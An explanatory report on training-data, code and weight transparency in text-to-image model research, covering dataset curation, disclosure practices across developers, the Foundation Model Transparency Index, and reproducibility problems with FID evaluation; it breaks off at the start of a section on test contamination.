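# Transparency of training datasets and code in image-generation research: what is disclosed, what is withheld and why

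## What an image generator is made from and what can be disclosed

A text-to-image model, such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro or Alibaba's Qwen-Image, is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description. Developers build one by training a neural network on an enormous number of image–text pairs, each a picture with text describing it, rather than by writing rules for drawing. They adjust the network until it can produce pictures that match new text. The pairs, along with any other material used to train the model, make up its training set.

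Transparency means publishing an image generator's training data, code and weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Some research groups release all three. Most developers of leading models do not identify the images they trained on, and they usually withhold the training set's sources and size even when anyone can download the model, according to *i1* (2026), a Princeton University study by Zeng, Luo and colleagues.

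### From web page to training set

GenLaw, a project on generative AI and the law, traces early image datasets from MNIST (1999), with 60,000 handwritten digits, to ImageNet (2009), with over 14 million pictures sorted by subject. Text-to-image models need sentences rather than subject labels, and the first ones learned from descriptions that people had written for photographs of birds and flowers. Later datasets took captions from the web, where many pictures have alt text, a short description that a screen reader can read aloud to a blind visitor. The makers of LAION-5B (2022) collected over five billion image–text pairs by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with detailed alt text. Some developers also license pictures from their owners or generate them with another model.

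Developers discard most of the raw material. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) give a count for nearly every step. Their team at the company Jasper Research started from 2.9 billion image-text pairs in existing open datasets. From the two largest, LAION and COYO, they removed every image below 512 × 512 pixels and every image that scored under 5 with a program that rates visual appeal. These two filters left about 91 million of some 2.8 billion images and accounted for nearly all the removals.

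Smaller sources and some synthetic images brought the pool to 121.1 million images. Safety filters, mainly detectors for sexual images, removed 2.5 million, and deduplication removed another 7.2 million. Duplicates matter because a model trained on many copies of a picture is more likely to memorise it closely enough to reproduce it. A simple fingerprint catches resized copies, and a neural network trained for copy detection catches crops and mirror images. A last round removed small images, images from stock-photo sites and images with watermarks, leaving 103.8 million.

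Alt text is short and often wrong, so developers next have another AI model write a synthetic caption for each picture, a step called recaptioning. Recaptioning took about 79% of the 175,000 GPU-hours that Aubin and colleagues used to build their dataset. The captions shape the model as much as the pictures do. When Zeng and colleagues trained a test model only on long captions, it scored 0.17 on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts that name a few objects. The same model scored 0.73 when a language model expanded the prompts into paragraphs.

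Developers disagree about how hard to filter. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the company MOSI Intelligence and partners, describes cutting about 5 billion images to 3 billion by removing only duplicates and AI-generated pictures, beyond any filtering already done in the source datasets. Its developers prefer to keep watermarked pictures and mention the watermark in the caption. In an early test, they trained one model on a cleaned version of LAION and another on the 43% of it that passed extra checks, such as size, brightness and watermarks. The model trained on the filtered images scored 0.12 for rendering text, compared with 0.52 for the other. Aubin and colleagues found that curation helped, as a model trained on MONET beat one trained on the same number of images drawn at random from the raw pool. These results may well be compatible, since the MOSS-Image baseline had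 already been deduplicated and recaptioned. Outsiders can make this comparison only because both groups published what they removed.

### Training, tuning and testing

Nearly all current generators learn by diffusion. The computer takes an image from the training set and adds random noise, from a little to enough to hide the picture completely. The network receives the noisy image and its caption and predicts how to remove the noise. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve the next prediction. The Princeton model, i1, repeated this process about a billion times in its first stage alone. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. In flow matching, the variant used in most leading systems, the network predicts ε − z₀, where ε is the noise and z₀ is the clean image, and training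 reduces the squared error of that prediction.

An image generator usually contains two parts trained earlier, either for it or for another model. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. The image autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and converts such grids back into pixels, so that the diffusion network can work on the smaller version. MOSS-Image uses a text encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family and the autoencoder from FLUX.2, a model by the German company Black Forest Labs, both without further training. Its text encoder has 9 billion weights, compared with 5 billion in its diffusion network. i1 uses the same autoencoder with a text encoder from Google. Each borrowed part has its own training set, so a developer can publish every picture used to train the diffusion network and still leave out data that shaped the model.

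Training starts with small images and moves to larger ones. Zeng and colleagues used 162.9 million images at 256 pixels, 9.7 million at 512 and 4.3 million at 1,024. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set, for example to make it follow prompts more closely or to teach it one style. Fine-tuning can greatly affect published scores. Zeng and colleagues report that many teams fine-tune on a public set, BLIP3o-60K, which earlier work found to raise GenEval results but not those on other benchmarks. A reader who does not know about the fine-tuning would mistake a high GenEval score for general ability.

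The last step is testing the model, where small technical choices can affect the results. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) ask every team using *GPIC*, a dataset and benchmark from Stanford University, to generate 50,000 images from the same captions and compare them statistically with a million real photographs that were not in the training data. They publish the code and the reference statistics, and they specify the software for shrinking pictures because common image libraries do it differently. This caution seems warranted, since Zeng and colleagues could not match the official scores on another benchmark, PRISM-Bench, and reran the test for every model in their comparison.

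### What each part lets an outsider do

A developer can publish any of these ingredients without the others, and each is useful for something different.

| Ingredient | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Images | Look for a particular picture, examine what the set contains, train another model on the same material |
| Links | Search for a website or an address, and download whatever pictures are still there |
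| Captions | See which words the model learned to connect with which pictures, and search for names |
| Filters | Work out what the developer removed, and rebuild the set from the same sources |
| Training code | Repeat the training, or change one choice and measure the effect |
| Weights | Run, test, fine-tune and alter the model without going through the developer |
| Evaluation code | Check the developer's scores and test other models on equal terms |
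| Compute used | Judge whether repeating the work is affordable |

The last row limits the usefulness of the others. The final training of i1 took about 708 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and the experiments that led to it used more than 700,000 chip-hours. Few universities could repeat that work, even with every file. Smaller checks are feasible, though. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained a simple reference model on 100 million images in about 40 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

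Three terms describe how much a developer has released. A closed model, such as GPT Image 2, can be used only through its developer's service. An open-weight model, such as Qwen-Image, has weights that anyone can download, but its developer has not released the training set or code. A fully open model, such as i1, comes with its weights, its training code, and either the training data or a complete recipe for obtaining it.

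Some releases fall between these terms. The MOSS-Image developers promise the weights, the training recipe and the evaluation tools, and they name their data sources. But they used an in-house detector to decide which pictures counted as AI-generated, and nobody can rebuild the same 3 billion images without it. Jasper Research published the MONET dataset and described how it chose the images, but withheld the code it used to choose them.

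### Degrees of data disclosure

Suppose a photographer took a picture of a red rowing boat frozen into a harbour and put it on her website in 2019 with the alt text "red boat in ice". She wants to know whether a certain image generator was trained on it.

If a developer publishes nothing about its training data, readers can only guess what the data contains. A one-line description helps little more. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) says its training pairs came from "web-scale, licensed, and synthetic sources", which tells readers that images from the web were included. Figures for the amount of data don't help much either. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports starting with roughly 10 billion pairs from "large-scale open-source datasets" and keeping about 1.3 billion. This shows that most of the pairs were discarded, but doesn't identify a dataset that readers could search.

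Someone who wants to know whether her picture of a boat was used for training can start with the named sources. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* lists sixteen, with record counts before and after cleaning. The second largest is ReLAION, a safety-revised version of LAION, which she can search herself. If the picture is there, the chance that it survived cleaning is roughly six in ten, since 1.19 billion of ReLAION's 1.95 billion records did. If it is in none of the sixteen sources, it probably wasn't used, though someone else may have reposted it at an address she doesn't know.

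A link dataset, such as LAION-5B, lists the web addresses and captions of images but does not contain the images themselves. If the developer publishes the final list used to train a model, a website owner can search it for the name of her site. A match is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model was trained on images from that site. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) required images that had certainly been used to train Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model trained on LAION data. About 10% of the links tried were dead, and the image behind a working link could have changed since training. The paper therefore could not guarantee that every image on its list had been in the training set.

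She can settle the question if she has the images themselves. Aubin and colleagues host the MONET image files and a search index, and supply copy-detection fingerprints that match a picture even after someone has cropped or mirrored it. They also trained a generator only on MONET, so if the boat picture is in MONET, it was in that generator's training set.

She can get such an answer without downloading anyone's dataset. *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 memo by Yacine Jernite for Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and datasets, describes search indexes and membership tests that let a person check whether one item is in the data. A developer could offer either while keeping the data private.

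*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, matches four kinds of disclosure to their main uses: a list of sources for assessing rights, the exact mixture for theoretical study, the filtering method for replication, and the full dataset for building new open models. The index accepts any one of the four, so a model can count as open-data because its developer explained the filters, even though a photographer assessing rights would still have no list of sources to search. The public summary that the EU AI Act requires for general-purpose models also describes the data without providing it.

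### Why images are harder to publish than a list

To publish a training set, a developer has to copy and distribute other people's pictures. GenLaw distinguishes work in the public domain, which anyone may copy, from publicly available work, which anyone can see but which may still belong to someone. The boat picture is publicly available in this sense. A licence on the dataset does not change who owns the pictures in it. MONET carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its makers state that their filters do not guarantee legal clearance and that users must check the terms themselves. Chandrasegaran and colleagues were stricter and accepted only pictures from Flickr and Wikimedia that were in the public domain, had no known restrictions or carried a licence permitting reuse. They found 110.6 million, a small fraction of what web-scale developers start from.

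Consent from the people in the pictures is a separate problem, because a photographer's licence does not show that they agreed. Aubin and colleagues did not blur faces or ask for consent. They offer to remove pictures of people who write to them, but only from later versions of the dataset. Earlier versions stay online so that other researchers can reproduce results.

Storage is a plainer obstacle. GPIC's 101 million or so fairly small pictures take up 12.9 terabytes. At the same size per picture, the 3 billion behind MOSS-Image would need about 380 terabytes, and somebody would have to pay for every download.

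A link dataset avoids most of this because it is small and its compilers copy no pictures. But links decay as owners delete pictures, websites close or move, and servers block automated downloads. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which describes an archive of public-domain pictures, cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later. Image datasets can shrink faster. RedCaps had 12 million images when its makers published it as a list of links in 2021, but Zeng and colleagues worked with 4.8 million because so many of the links were dead. For *Theia* (2026), researchers wanted 100,000 intact pictures from Incidents1M, whose makers share only links because of copyright and bandwidth. They had to write a program that replaced each permanently failed download with a picture from the remaining 1.7 million addresses.

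Two groups that download images from the same list of addresses in different years therefore train on different pictures, often without knowing how they differ. Whoever controls an address can also replace the picture there, either by accident or to corrupt the models trained on it. Each new download also costs the original websites money, and many of those websites belong to public institutions. For these reasons, GPIC, MONET and Public Domain 12M all store the images themselves.

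If the photographer removes her photo of the boat from her website, later downloads of a link dataset will not include it unless someone has reposted it. A stored copy remains until the people who run the archive agree to remove it.

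## What developers have chosen to publish since 2021

For most of the period since 2021, no law specified what developers of image generators had to publish about their training data, so they decided for themselves. Many still release weights, and several describe at length how they filter and caption their images, but few of the leading developers still name their sources.

### The first large models

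In February 2021 OpenAI published its paper on DALL·E, a text-to-image model trained on far more captioned pictures than earlier ones. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) reported training on 250 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet. They named two public datasets among them: Conceptual Captions, with 3.3 million pairs, and a filtered part of YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr pictures. This is far from a full list, since Conceptual Captions makes up little more than 1% of the total, but outsiders could search the two named datasets.

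Ramesh and colleagues also disclosed that some of their test photographs had ended up in DALL·E's training set, though without their MS-COCO captions. They tested the model on MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs drawn from YFCC100M, which was also a source of training data. They controlled for the overlap and found that it made no appreciable difference.

OpenAI published code for the part of DALL·E that compresses images, but withheld the 12-billion-parameter network that turns a prompt into an image. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) dates the trend towards closed image models from this decision, and lists OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen and Parti among those that followed.

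Google kept its image generator Imagen closed but published findings that other developers could use. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reported that enlarging the language model that reads the prompt improved Imagen's pictures much more than enlarging the diffusion network. Within a year, a group called DeepFloyd, with Stability AI and the German non-profit LAION as major contributors, had based its own generator, IF, on the paper and released the weights. Claims about data are harder for outsiders to use. The paper also stated that Imagen set a record on MS-COCO "without ever training on COCO", and a reader would need the training set to check that.

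LAION had meanwhile begun to build public datasets on the same scale. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes a procedure simple enough to repeat. LAION's volunteers searched Common Crawl's files for pictures with alt text, and dropped any with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image. After removing duplicates, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples. This left 413 million pairs, well over DALL·E's 250 million. The dataset still depended on private data, because OpenAI had released CLIP without the pictures used to train it.

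Stable Diffusion followed in 2022. Researchers at the University of Munich and the company Runway developed it with computing power from Stability AI and trained it on LAION's larger dataset, LAION-5B. The *Training data* page of an online guide to the model lists the three parts they used: one with English captions, one with high-resolution pictures, and one with pictures that a program had scored at 5 or more for visual appeal. The photographer with the frozen red boat could have looked for her picture in all three. Anyone could also download the model's weights.

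In December 2022, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence went further with AltDiffusion, a multilingual model built on Stable Diffusion 2. It named the datasets and released both the weights and the training code, so anyone could obtain all three for a model close to the best open ones of the time.

### Weights without a list of sources

The European Open Source AI Index is the best record of what developers have published since 2021. It is a public database of generative models whose developers release at least some of their parts. A small team of academics and community members maintains it, according to Radboud University's *Current resources* page. Open source normally means that people can inspect, change and pass on a program's source, but it is unclear what the source of an image generator is, so the editors judge each component separately. The entries from 2026 cover twelve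 points, including the data, weights and training code, the documentation of each, and the licence.

The table gives the index's findings for six image models. "Gated" means that users must accept conditions, and in some cases leave contact details, before downloading the weights.

| Model | Released | Training data | Weights | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | December 2022 | Named datasets, apparently public | Open | Released |
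| DeepFloyd IF | April 2023 | Partly LAION, partly internal datasets | Gated | None found |
| PixArt-Sigma | April 2024 | Undisclosed internal dataset | Open | Released |
| OmniGen | October 2024 | Dataset released | Open | Fine-tuning code only |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | LAION-5B named, but wording unclear | Gated | None found |
| Bria 3.2 | May 2025 | Licensed pictures, no public sources found | Gated | Proprietary |

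Of the six, only the index's *AltDiffusion* entry has all three ingredients. Four months later, according to the *DeepFloyd* entry, IF's developers had added private datasets to the LAION pictures and released no training code. Stability AI's own later model is harder to judge. The editors note in the *Stable Diffusion* entry that the company's language about data is "not very clear", and that the code it links to only runs the model.

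The decline was uneven. *PixArt-Sigma*, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and two Chinese universities, published its training code but kept its images private, according to the *PixArt* entry. For the Beijing Academy's OmniGen, the *OmniGen* entry links to the dataset and weights, but only to code for fine-tuning. Anyone retraining either model would have to replace what is missing, and PixArt-Sigma's images are probably much harder to replace than OmniGen's training code.

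Bria says that it trains only on licensed pictures, but the editors found no public list of its sources. In these entries, "None found" means only that the editors looked and found nothing. Their *Bria* entry also wrongly describes the company's non-commercial Creative Commons licence as approved by the Open Source Initiative, which does not approve licences that forbid commercial use. The entries are useful summaries, but their links are worth checking when something important depends on the details.

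An earlier study, *Rethinking open source generative AI*, applied a 14-part version of this approach to more than 45 text and image systems. It found that many models that developers call open source are "open weight" at best. That is a fair description of the most prominent downloadable image models today.

#### FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and ERNIE-Image

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev] in November 2025 with gated weights and a non-commercial licence. In the *FLUX* entry, last generated in April 2026, the editors found no training code, technical paper, hardware information or list of data sources. The company had published a blog post, and a model card covering how to run the model, its risks and its licence. Other developers can still build on the release, and ERNIE-Image, i1 and MOSS-Image all use its autoencoder.

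Alibaba published much more about Qwen-Image, which it released in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (ComfyUI Wiki, *Qwen-Image Family*). According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers collected "billions of image-text pairs", of which about 55% are classed as nature, 27% as design, 13% as people and 5% as synthetic data. "Nature" includes cities, food and indoor scenes, along with anything that did not clearly belong under design or people. "Synthetic data" means text that a program has drawn onto images, since the team deliberately left out pictures made by other AI models.

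The developers then describe seven stages of filtering, applied as training went on. In the first, they removed damaged files, duplicates, pictures smaller than 256 pixels, and sexual, violent or otherwise offensive material. In the second, they discarded pictures that were rotated, blurred, too bright or too dark, oversaturated, nearly blank, or so busy that the texture was probably noise. In the third, they split the training set into three parts, one with the original text from the web, one with synthetic captions from Alibaba's own Qwen-VL model, and one combining the two. They then used two matching models to remove pairs in which the text did not fit the picture.

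The developers say they kept the web captions because web text supplies knowledge that synthetic captions often lack, such as plant names and "cartoon IPs". They add that their captioning model could not identify all of these. IP stands for intellectual property, so "cartoon IPs" evidently means characters that somebody owns. The training set therefore included pictures of named cartoon characters, and the developers wanted the model trained on their names. In the report's account of data collection, the developers do not name the websites, archives or companies that supplied the pictures. The photographer can guess only that her boat would count as "nature".

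Baidu made a similar choice with ERNIE-Image in April 2026. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) states that closed models make in-depth academic research difficult, and it calls ERNIE-Image open source. Baidu released the weights of the model and of a faster version, along with a program that expands short prompts. The training images came from an "internal data pool". The report gives the settings of a later tuning step to two decimal places, but its account of the training data describes the pool as massive without giving its size.

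Baidu does, however, describe well how it used the pool. It first trained a model to sort every picture into one of 10,000 categories, then had another model write all the captions, emphasizing any words visible in the picture. A third model scored each picture for visual appeal. The scores and category sizes determined how often each category, and each picture within it, appeared in training, so that common subjects did not crowd out rare ones. Baidu also released the scoring model, which lets outsiders apply one of the actual filters to their own pictures.

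When developers name the exact filters they used, rather than saying only that they filtered for visual appeal, outsiders can look for flaws in the selection. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper about "fully open training recipes", the developers say that they removed every picture that scored below 60 on ArtiMuse, a program that rates visual appeal, or below 4.0 on DeQA-Score, which rates image quality. They also name the two Qwen models that wrote their captions. A few months earlier, Baidu's team had tested ArtiMuse and found that it gave high scores to ordinary snapshots, such as amateur group dances in public parks, and to unremarkable black-and-white pictures. Readers of both papers can therefore suspect that LLaDA-Image's filter let through more of these pictures than its developers intended.

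### Closed services

OpenAI's approach to disclosing training data has changed considerably since DALL·E. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026 for the company's newest image generator, describes the data in one four-sentence paragraph that covers both versions of the model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The training data included publicly available material from the internet, material obtained through partnerships with third parties, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. OpenAI filtered the data for quality, tried to reduce personal information, and used safety classifiers against harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors.

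OpenAI's paragraph rules out almost no source of images. Any picture on a public web page could be in the first group. OpenAI does not name the third parties, and the word "including" leaves room for sources it does not mention. Because users are among the sources, a photograph that the photographer kept off the open web could still have reached OpenAI through a customer who uploaded it for editing. The paragraph begins "Like OpenAI's other models", and nothing in it is specific to pictures except the two models' names. It does not give the number of images or mention captions.

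The card contains very little about the training data but a fair amount about how the service handles bad requests. OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts written to produce prohibited images and reports results for each category, including hate and self-harm. An undetected violation reached the user in 1.09% of tests with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0. The company adds that these prompts are not typical of normal use and that the automated labels may contain errors.

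Midjourney publishes even less. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, which covers version 7 of the model, lists "Not disclosed" under each of 20 questions about training data.

### Which disclosures went first

The following table puts the main systems side by side.

| System | Data | Captions and filters | Weights | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E (2021) | 250 million pairs, two datasets named | Details of collection in an appendix | Withheld | Withheld, apart from code for the image encoder |
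| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | Three named parts of LAION-5B | Web captions; filters for resolution, watermarks and appeal | Open | Public code repository |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | "Billions" of pairs, shares by subject, no sources | Seven filter stages and three kinds of caption described | Open | Not released |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (2025) | No source list | No technical paper | Gated | Not released |
| ERNIE-Image (2026) | "Internal data pool" | Described; scoring model released | Open | Not among the released items |
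| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (2026) | General kinds of source | Filters mentioned briefly, captions not at all | Withheld | Withheld |
| Midjourney V7 (2025) | Nothing | Nothing | Withheld | Withheld |

Which disclosures ended first depends on the kind of developer. OpenAI withheld the weights first, and in 2021 it still gave the size of the training set and two of its sources. Developers that do release weights seem to have first stopped publishing a complete list of sources. IF's developers were mixing public and private images in April 2023, and a year later PixArt-Sigma's developers disclosed no dataset, though they still published their training code. The evidence for this order is thin, because IF was also released without training code, OmniGen's developers kept publishing data, and a dozen prominent systems are not a random sample.

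Outside the closed services, developers still share weights, often with conditions. They also still describe their filters and captions, some in more detail than before. Ramesh and colleagues covered data collection in two paragraphs and an appendix, while Alibaba's developers took several pages. The added detail helps other laboratories much more than it helps photographers. Smaller research teams, including the one behind i1, still publish everything.

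### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The table above relies on reading documents one at a time. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tried to measure companies' transparency systematically through the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on, and most of those in the index produce text. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Midjourney, the only company scored for an image model, tied with xAI for last place at 14.

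#### How a company earns a point

Each question, which the index calls an indicator, scores either zero or one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and code, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Twenty of the first 34 are about data. Of those, twelve cover where the data came from, three cover how the company processed it, and five cover its size, content and availability.

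Wan and colleagues set a written standard for every point. For the size of the training set, a company must give a figure to at least one significant digit, separately for text, images and other material, counting only what the model trained on. DALL·E's 250 million pairs would probably qualify, while Qwen-Image's "billions" probably would not. For sources, a company needs to name only the five largest of each kind. The researchers adopted this limit after finding that companies disclosed nothing when asked for every source.

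A company can earn some points by saying that it cannot reveal the information. For example, it can earn the point on how much it paid for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid an answer. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that the public has the information.

Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with the help of an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two members of the team then scored each answer independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. They settled the rest by discussion and sent the results to the companies, which could object or publish new information. Their responses raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it is willing to make.

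Midjourney did not submit a report, and the researchers found nothing that earned it any of the 34 points for what went into its model. They came close to giving it one because Google Cloud had announced that Midjourney had chosen it as its infrastructure provider, but they could not tell whether this was still true for the current model. Midjourney scored 14 points in total, five for information about the release, such as a change log and terms of use, and nine for matters such as its rules for users.

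The index covers very little of the image industry. Stability AI did not reply to Wan and colleagues' invitation, and Adobe and Baidu declined. Wan and colleagues scored each company on one flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and they list all three as producing text. A company's score is therefore at most weak evidence of how it treats its image models. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points on where its data came from and none of the five on the data's size, content and availability, which is consistent with the four sentences in its latest system card.

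#### What the fall from 58 to 40 means

Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated. The 18-point drop is a poor measure of that deterioration because the researchers changed the test. Nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 had been rewritten, split or merged. They deliberately made several questions stricter. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even just "text generation", but now it must list the abilities that it specifically trained for.

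The index also assessed a different set of companies in 2025. Some from the 2024 edition were missing, and four were new. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the new companies were Alibaba (which scored 26), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 49, and the fall from 2024 would have been roughly half as large.

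In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Filling in the 2024 report had led companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. A company that stops taking part may therefore score lower even though it has withdrawn nothing. It is reasonable to call this a loss of transparency, since the public ends up with less information, but it differs from deleting a dataset or taking down a paper.

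Individual companies' scores are better evidence. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years scored lower in 2025, with drops of 14 points for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, while IBM and Writer improved a great deal. The new questions still weaken these comparisons, so the most convincing cases are those in which a company stopped answering a question it had answered before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

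On the five questions about the size, content and availability of training data, companies earned an average of 15% of the points, and eight of the 13 earned none. That average was the lowest for any topic, and data had been among the weakest areas in both earlier editions. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

IBM's result suggests that secrecy is avoidable. The company earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, and 95 points overall, in the same market and under much the same laws as its competitors. Wan and colleagues see lawsuits and competition as reasons for companies to withhold information, but they attribute much of the variation in disclosure to choice. The comparison with Midjourney is limited because IBM's scored model produces text and the company sells mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions about training data than individuals who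 want a picture.

Whether a company releases its model weights is a weak guide to what else it discloses. Companies with open weights scored higher on average than companies without them, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, whereas Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose downloadable models are far better known, averaged 30.

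## The case for releasing data, code and weights to researchers

Researchers who object to this decline argue that if a laboratory reports a new method that produces better pictures and nobody else can repeat the work, the report is not yet a scientific result. *MLRC 2026*, an announcement from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, calls reproducibility "foundational to science". It adds that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, because a paper contains many claims and there are several ways to repeat one.

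### Three ways to repeat a result

Researchers use conflicting names for these kinds of repetition, so it is safer to describe them plainly. ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, for a 2026 conference on information retrieval, uses "replicability" when a different team works with the same set-up and "reproducibility" when a different team works with a different set-up.

| Task | Question it answers | What an outsider needs |
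|---|---|---|
| Rerun the experiment | Does the same procedure give the same result? | The training images and captions, the training code with every setting, the evaluation code |
| Reach the finding with new materials | Does the finding hold beyond the original data? | A full description of the method, the evaluation code, other suitable images |
| Attribute an improvement to its cause | Which change made the difference? | The training code, and a training set that stays fixed while one thing changes |

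All three usually require enough computing power to train a model.

Rerunning an experiment mainly catches mistakes, and it can work well when outsiders have everything they need. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 24 copies of a small generator with the same starting weights, order of images and random noise. Tiny rounding differences between graphics processors still made the copies' weights differ, typically by 5–6%, but their scores were almost identical. But if a developer fine-tuned an existing model, a rerun also needs the data from every earlier stage. Blankvoort warns that developers often claim full openness while obscuring some of those stages.

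Outsiders can test a finding on new images, but they may need the original ones to explain a different result. Google reported in 2022 that Imagen improved when it used a larger language model to process the prompt. Zeng and colleagues, using newer language models and public images, found that a larger one was not necessarily better. Both results may be right, since the teams used different language models, networks and images. But nobody outside Google can train on Imagen's data, so it is hard to find out which difference matters.

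Attributing an improvement to a specific change is the most demanding task. A new model usually differs from the previous one in its training images, captions, network and tuning, so someone has to retrain the model with only one change to measure its effect, as Zeng and colleagues did in more than 300 controlled experiments for i1. Dufour and colleagues cite an earlier study of GANs, an older type of image generator, which found that most reported gains disappeared once every method had the same tuning budget. If a developer reports only the finished model's score, readers can't tell whether its gain would also disappear under equal tuning.

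### Scores that depend on code

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the most common score for image generators. FID measures how closely a large set of generated pictures resembles a large set of real ones. A program first resizes every picture to 299 × 299 pixels and feeds it to Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects. Near the end of its calculation, the network represents each picture as 2,048 numbers that reflect features such as shapes and textures.

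The program then averages these lists over the real pictures (μ₁) and over the generated ones (μ₂). It also calculates a covariance matrix for each set (Σ₁ and Σ₂), which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The score is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr means the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same averages and covariances score 0.

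With only one number per picture, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the number averages 5 in both sets, with a standard deviation of 2 among the real pictures and 1 among the generated ones, the FID is (5 − 5)² + (2 − 1)² = 1, because the generated pictures are less varied. Heusel and colleagues also checked that the score rose steadily as they added more blur, noise or black rectangles to photographs of faces.

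The FID formula doesn't specify how to resize a picture, but the method used can greatly affect the score. When a program shrinks a photograph, it should blur it slightly first, and blur it more the further it shrinks it. Otherwise fine details such as hair turn into jagged artefacts. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the standard FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main machine-learning libraries, did not adjust the blur. They shrank one set of real face photographs properly, then shrank the same set with each library's method. The FID between the results was about 4.3, although it should have been about 0 because the photographs were the same.

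Using different libraries to resize images could easily spoil a comparison between two papers. One team may publish statistics for the real photographs, and another may use them to score generated pictures that it resized with a different library. Parmar and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2, a strong generator of faces at the time. It scored 2.98 when they resized both sets properly and 7.45 when they used PyTorch's method on the generated pictures alone. Recent methods typically differed by less than 1 point on the same faces, so the choice of library could change a score more than a better method did.

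File compression had an even larger effect. Parmar and colleagues saved photos of real faces as JPEG files at quality 75, the default in a popular image library, and compared them with uncompressed copies. People could not see the difference, but the FID was about 21, roughly seven times StyleGAN2's score.

Compressing a generator's output can also improve its score without any change to the model. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on JPEG photographs of churches, it scored 4.00. They then compressed its output slightly, and the score improved to 3.48 because the generated pictures had some of the same faint compression marks as the real ones.

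The preparation of the training images also affects the score. Parmar and colleagues shrank a set of faces in four ways, trained StyleGAN2 on each version and scored all the results with the same program. Models trained on the crudest version averaged 4.82, while those trained on properly resized photographs averaged 6.21. The crudest version probably scored better because crude resizing discards detail, which makes the images easier to imitate. A reader who knew only the scores would choose the worse training set. To avoid this, the reader needs the code that prepared the data as well as the code that calculated the score.

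Parmar and colleagues released a corrected program, but *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) still warns that results can vary dramatically between libraries, and even between versions of one library. The number of pictures also affects the score. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) lists a published FID of 1.73 for the model VAR-d30, but estimates 1.13 from 300,000 pictures with a method designed to reduce the bias of the usual calculation. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) gives 1.97 for the same model, probably because of different sampling settings. A reader would need the code and settings to work out which of these numbers to compare with a new model's.

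Publishing evaluation code solves most of these problems. It takes little work and doesn't reveal where a company got its pictures, so this is the easiest part of the researchers' case to accept.

### Test material in the training set

Researchers cannot tell from evaluation code whether an image generator trained on the test photographs or on the benchmark's prompts. If it did, it may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

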